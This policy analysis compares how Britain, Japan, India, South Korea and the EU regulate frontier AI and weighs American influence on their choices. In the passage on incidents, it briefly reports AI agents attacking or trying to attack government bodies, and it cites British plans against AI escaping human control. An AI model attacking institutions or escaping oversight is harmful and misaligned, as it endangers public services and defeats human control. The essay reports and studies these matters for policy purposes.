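| EU | Yes | The regulator can evaluate models | Yes, for serious incidents |

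British regulators apply existing laws to AI in their own fields. Britain had no AI-specific legislation, according to a House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate. Japan has an AI law, the AI Promotion Act of May 2025. It lets the government investigate companies and advise them, but a company that ignores the advice faces no consequences, according to Faisal (2026) in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*.

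India relies on its Information Technology Act of 2000 and its data protection act of 2023, which cover data security and synthetic content (India Briefing, *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses*, 2026). A 2022 order from India's cybersecurity agency gives organisations six hours to report cyberattacks, including attacks on AI systems, but it would not cover a model that taught a user to make a weapon.

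The Gulf states have mostly issued principles. The UAE published a charter on AI in 2024, and Saudi Arabia's data authority has a set of ethics principles, but neither document requires developers to test their models. G42's safety framework is a voluntary company commitment.

Spending on safety is harder to compare. Britain committed £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI, which now has more than a hundred technical experts. India's cabinet approved about 104 billion rupees for its national AI programme in March 2024 and set aside roughly 205 million of that, or 0.2 per cent, for safe and trusted AI. There are no comparable public figures for Japan, the UAE or Saudi Arabia.

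### The British bill, step by step

Britain has the fullest public record, because ministers have had to explain to Parliament for more than two years why the frontier AI bill has not appeared. The table lists the main steps alongside events in the partnership with the United States.

| Date | The bill | The partnership |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech repeats Labour's promise of binding rules but contains no AI bill | The two institutes had agreed to test together in April |
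| January 2025 | The government says it will make UK AISI a statutory body and consult on legislation | President Trump takes office a week later |
| March 2025 | A minister promises a public consultation "in due course" | Vance had attacked AI regulation in Paris in February |
| June 2025 | The Guardian reports that ministers have replaced a short bill with plans for a broader one | The Technology Prosperity Deal follows in September |
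| December 2025 | Kendall prefers action in "specific areas" to one large bill | American officials suspend the deal |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech again contains no AI bill | An American order on testing frontier models follows in June |
| July 2026 | Narayan defends voluntary access to models | Washington had just cut off and restored Anthropic's models |
| October 2026 | The government considers incident reporting through a cybersecurity bill | The White House stops blocking UK AISI's early tests |
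| November 2026 | A committee of MPs calls for legislation | Britain signs the San Francisco Declaration |

The delay to the UK's AI bill began before Trump won the 2024 election. The new Labour government was expected to announce the bill that July but pulled it at the last minute without giving a reason, according to GZERO Media's *From Sunak to Starmer*. American pressure may have prolonged the delay, but it could have started it only if ministers were already worried about the Biden administration, which supported safety testing.

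The government's explanations then changed. In early 2025 it said it was refining its proposals, but by the end of the year Kendall was considering particular problems. In a December 2025 debate, Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, objected that existing enforcement was designed for services provided by people and that Britain had no equivalent for automated ones (Hansard, 2025).

Ministers gave their fullest defence in a House of Lords debate on 4 June 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Liz Lloyd, a technology minister, argued that AI has so many uses that most systems should be regulated where people use them, by regulators who know their own industries. In January, the government had asked 19 of those regulators for plans to enable safe innovation. Regulating AI where it is used makes sense for a tool that helps a hospital choose drugs, but it works less well for a model that can attack a power grid,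 because the danger begins with the developer and no British regulator supervises frontier models. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who had called the debate, asked what would happen in fields without a competent regulator.

Several peers cited the United States in arguing for regulation, two days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews of new models. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, asked whether Britain would require testing before release "as the US has now done", which overstated the order because its reviews were voluntary. Lord Taylor described the order more accurately and wanted Britain to go further by making its own review mandatory. The American example was therefore encouraging some British politicians to ask for stricter rules, at least for a few weeks. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, drew the opposite conclusion and proposed a lighter transatlantic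 system built through trade agreements.

Ministers changed their argument after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models. On 8 July, Narayan told MPs that Britain could test closed frontier models before release because of "capability, not statute", according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law, and called Britain's access "very tenuous". He did not rule out legislation but said it would have to improve on an arrangement that already worked. Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, replied that UK AISI had only a short time to test Fable 5 and could not verify the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. Narayan disagreed that the tests were inadequate.

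Developers left UK AISI out of early testing that September, although Britain had passed no law that could have offended them. This weakens Narayan's case for the voluntary arrangement. It also helps show when dependence on American models began to influence British policy. That dependence became a public reason for caution in July 2026, two years after the bill first failed to appear, so it may explain why Britain still has no law, but probably not why ministers first delayed the bill.

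Incidents have had the clearest effect. Breese recounts that, before the British government's October announcement, AI agents had reportedly attacked or tried to attack government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will consider how to identify and report serious incidents and near misses, and how to protect hospitals and utilities from AI that escapes human control. In the accompanying speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised to "legislate wherever necessary". These are plans, and the new duties might fall more on operators of essential services than on developers.

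*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in British safety rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee also wants developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm. It values UK AISI but notes that cooperation does not guarantee action when the institute and a developer disagree about a model's safety. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, belongs to the governing party, so ministers will find the report harder to dismiss than a campaign group's petition.

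TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* reported that campaigners for binding rules worry about industry lobbying and American pressure. The official record is consistent with both, but it also supports the simpler explanation that governments of both parties have worried that rules would discourage growth. In June, Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, still wanted a short law that would work through existing regulators.

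### Japan moves towards penalties

Japan's government began drafting penalties for AI companies in November 2026. Until then, Japan had looked like the clearest case of a partner that preferred promoting AI to regulating it. Its 2025 law had no penalties, and in July 2026 parliament eased limits on using personal data to develop AI, though it also strengthened safeguards against misuse, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026).

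日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports that a working group in Japan's Cabinet Office presented the idea of adding safety duties and orders backed by penalties to the country's AI law on 11 November. A week later the group published a fuller outline, which would cover providers of AI powerful enough to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. They would have to take safety measures and report to the government. If the measures were inadequate, officials could issue a recommendation and then an order. Penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, and foreign companies would be included, according to 日本時事新聞. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026) reports that the government's AI strategy panel outlined a draft bill on 27 November.

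Faisal puts the maximum penalties at a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and a year in prison. A large American developer could easily afford the fine. The powers to inspect companies and issue orders matter more, although Japanese officials would need cooperation to inspect an office in San Francisco. The published outlines do not make clear whether the required safety measures include testing before release.

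Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, between the working group's two drafts. Despite the declaration and the AI Opportunity Statement, Japanese officials drafted duties that would apply to American companies.

New AI models are the most likely reason for Japan's policy change. In June 2026 the government revised its national AI plan, only six months after adopting it, because the technology was advancing so quickly. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft warned of cyberattacks with models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. An American company therefore influenced Japanese policy by building a dangerous model, without Washington needing to give advice. The plan also called for more cooperation with foreign agencies, so Japanese officials may have taken ideas from American or British testers. Minutes of the working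 group would help show whether they did.

Japan's draft counts against the British argument about access. Japan also depends on American frontier models, and its institute gets less access to them than Britain's does, yet its government is willing to propose binding duties. Japan may be more confident because American chipmakers need its machines and materials, or it may expect to soften the bill before parliament votes. If the duties on foreign developers disappear after talks with American officials, that would be much stronger evidence of American pressure than anything in the British record.

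### India reconsiders a law

India preferred light AI rules before its AI partnership with the United States began. In April 2023 the IT ministry told parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. The governance guidelines it published in November 2025 kept that approach, relying on existing laws, voluntary measures and seven principles, including "innovation over restraint". India had promised Washington nine months earlier to reduce regulatory barriers, but the guidelines would probably have looked much the same without that promise.

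The Indian government became more open to AI legislation in 2026. In April, a new government body, the AI Governance and Economic Group, was preparing to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) reported that by September the government was saying India might need a dedicated AI law.

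The United States did influence this debate, though not as Kratsios had hoped when he rejected global AI governance in Delhi. In July S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, said that the "loudest voice against AI regulation was from the US", but that the US was now restricting access to frontier models. He took this as a sign of how thinking had evolved, according to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026). This is unusually direct evidence that a partner's official learned from American conduct. But the governance group had begun its work two months before the June restrictions, so the restrictions can at most have strengthened the case for a law. Krishnan also said India was drawing lessons from the EU.

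If India writes AI rules, European law may have more influence on the text. Pattanaik recommends borrowing the EU's method of matching duties to risk and applying the same rules to the state as to business. On 8 October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within 30 days and an important role for industry in regulation, according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). The paper had not appeared by 6 December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models.

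The telecoms regulator moved faster and published draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunications on 30 October. *TRAI & AI* (Rai, 2026) treats them as a possible roadmap for other fields. The guidelines cover companies that use AI in telephone networks and would not require frontier developers to test their models.

India announced an AI Safety Institute in January 2025, to be built from a network of universities and other research bodies. The timing suggests that the Bletchley and Seoul summits prompted the announcement more than the Trump–Modi technology programme, which came two weeks later. Almost two years after the announcement, the institute had so little public presence that an opinion article was titled *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026). The article warned that if India waited, other countries would decide what AI safety means for the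 developing world. So far, India has adopted the idea of a safety institute but has done little testing.

### South Korea, an ally with a binding law

South Korea is the best example of a country that has aligned with Washington and still adopted binding AI rules. It has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, depends on American trade and signed a Technology Prosperity Deal. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026 despite American complaints about other Korean digital laws.

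South Korea requires developers whose models used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare for safety incidents and submit the results to the government. The threshold matches the one in the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI and is ten times the EU's. Korean officials may have borrowed it from the Americans or chosen it because it spares domestic companies from these requirements.

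Korea's law is binding but mild. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. The law shows that an American ally can pass binding rules, but it does not rule out that American pressure keeps such rules mild. Korean companies also wanted mild rules, and the Assembly passed the law before Trump returned to office. Comparing successive drafts of the detailed rules with American trade demands would help separate the influence of American pressure from that of Korean companies.

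### The European Union inside Pax Silica

The EU joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and kept its AI Act. On 2 August, the European Commission gained power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the largest models must test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand information, conduct its own evaluations and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

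A government can thus join an American supply-chain coalition and still have one of the world's strictest AI laws. The Pax Silica Declaration does not mention regulation, which makes this less surprising. The European case would be a better test if Washington had required changes to the AI Act as a condition of membership and the EU had refused to make them.

The EU also has a larger market than most middle powers. A developer that withdrew its models from Europe would lose hundreds of millions of potential users, far more than it would lose by leaving Britain. Pressure can still lead the EU to soften its rules. In November 2025, after complaints from European companies and American officials, the Commission proposed postponing rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, but kept the main duties on the largest models. The proposal does not show whose complaints mattered most.

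### American rules are changing too

Aligning with Washington meant something different in December 2026 than it had a year earlier. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The three states require more of frontier developers on these subjects than Britain, Japan or India does. Companies that might object to a British reporting duty already accept one in California.

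This makes British fears of losing access less convincing for incident reporting than for independent testing before release, which goes further than those state laws. But the federal government is also moving towards outside checks. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Three bills in Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

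A partner copying American practice would have avoided regulation in early 2025 but might require audits in late 2026. Japan's draft and Krishnan's remarks both came after the change in US practice, so their governments could be following Washington even as they introduce rules that Washington once opposed. Alternatively, all three governments may have reacted separately to the same models.

### Do partners pass practices on?

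Japan has the best claim to have spread an AI safety code. It launched the Hiroshima process as chair of the G7 in 2023, and that October the process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code asks developers to test models before and after release, share information about incidents and protect model weights. The House of Lords Library notes that the Seoul declaration of May 2024 supported putting the code into practice. The same month, Japan launched a supporters' group of 49 countries and regions, including India and the UAE.

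The process has also affected behaviour somewhat. Since 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, has invited companies to report publicly on how they follow the code, and about twenty organisations took part in the first round. Companies write these reports themselves, so the reports are better evidence that companies disclose their practices than that they test their models well. No Indian or Emirati developer is known to have begun testing models because its government joined the group.

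The G7 code repeats promises that leading American developers made to the White House in July 2023 to test models, share information about risks and guard model weights. If the code's drafters took these from the White House list, American commitments reached dozens of countries through Japanese diplomacy, and a study of bilateral deals with Washington alone would miss that influence.

Britain has passed on institutions and expertise through its testing software and the example of its institute. It also organised the international scientific report that grew out of the Bletchley summit. According to Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, more than 100 experts wrote the report with advice from a panel nominated by over thirty governments. They add that a British industry of more than 12,500 people now checks AI systems for customers. The industry's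 foreign contracts could spread testing methods further than diplomacy does if buyers ask for safety tests as well as proof that a product works.

It is hard to find a Gulf or Indian safety practice that another country has copied. G42's chip tracking is a security practice, not a safety one. The multilingual testing that developers promised at India's summit is a better candidate to copy, since it could benefit Kenya or Indonesia as much as India. Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) argues that Indian AI legislation could set an example for other emerging economies, but India has not passed any yet.

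### Why cause is so hard to establish

Comparing five countries is not enough to separate the effects of six or more plausible causes. American advice, European law, domestic politics and industry lobbying all changed during the same two years, while new models were released and alarming incidents occurred. At least three of these could explain Japan's draft bill.

Washington and its partners also chose each other. Britain and Japan began testing before they signed their Technology Prosperity Deals, so comparing them with the UAE cannot show that the deals caused the testing. Similarly, a government that dislikes regulation may be keener to sign an American text in favour of growth, in which case that dislike would explain both its weak rules and its signature.

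Official explanations are limited evidence of whether a minister gave in to American pressure. Ministers who did are unlikely to admit it, and their opponents have good reason to suspect it either way. The lack of any mention of pressure in Hansard is therefore weak evidence that none occurred. The timing of decisions is more reliable evidence, as the first delay to the British bill shows.

A better study would cover perhaps forty countries, including some that sought an American partnership and failed to get one. Researchers would break each law into separate duties, such as testing before release or reporting incidents, and record when each duty entered or left the drafts. They could then compare those dates with meetings, trade demands and licence decisions. They would also need to record how many models the government tested afterwards, how many incidents companies reported, how much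 money and staff the testers had, and whether any developer delayed a release.

The June 2026 cut-off is a natural experiment because it surprised every country but hurt some more than others. Researchers could measure how much each country relied on American models before June, then compare how its proposed rules changed over the following year. Suppose the least dependent countries added two safety duties on average and the most dependent added one. If both groups had been adding duties at the same rate before the cut-off, the one-duty difference would be a rough estimate of how much dependence held governments back. The estimate would be less reliable if the dependent countries had also suffered fewer AI incidents, so the study would have to count those too.

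Interviews with the officials who drafted the rules could explain the remaining differences. The interviews should include people who worked on abandoned proposals, because a duty dropped under American pressure before publication would not appear in any law.
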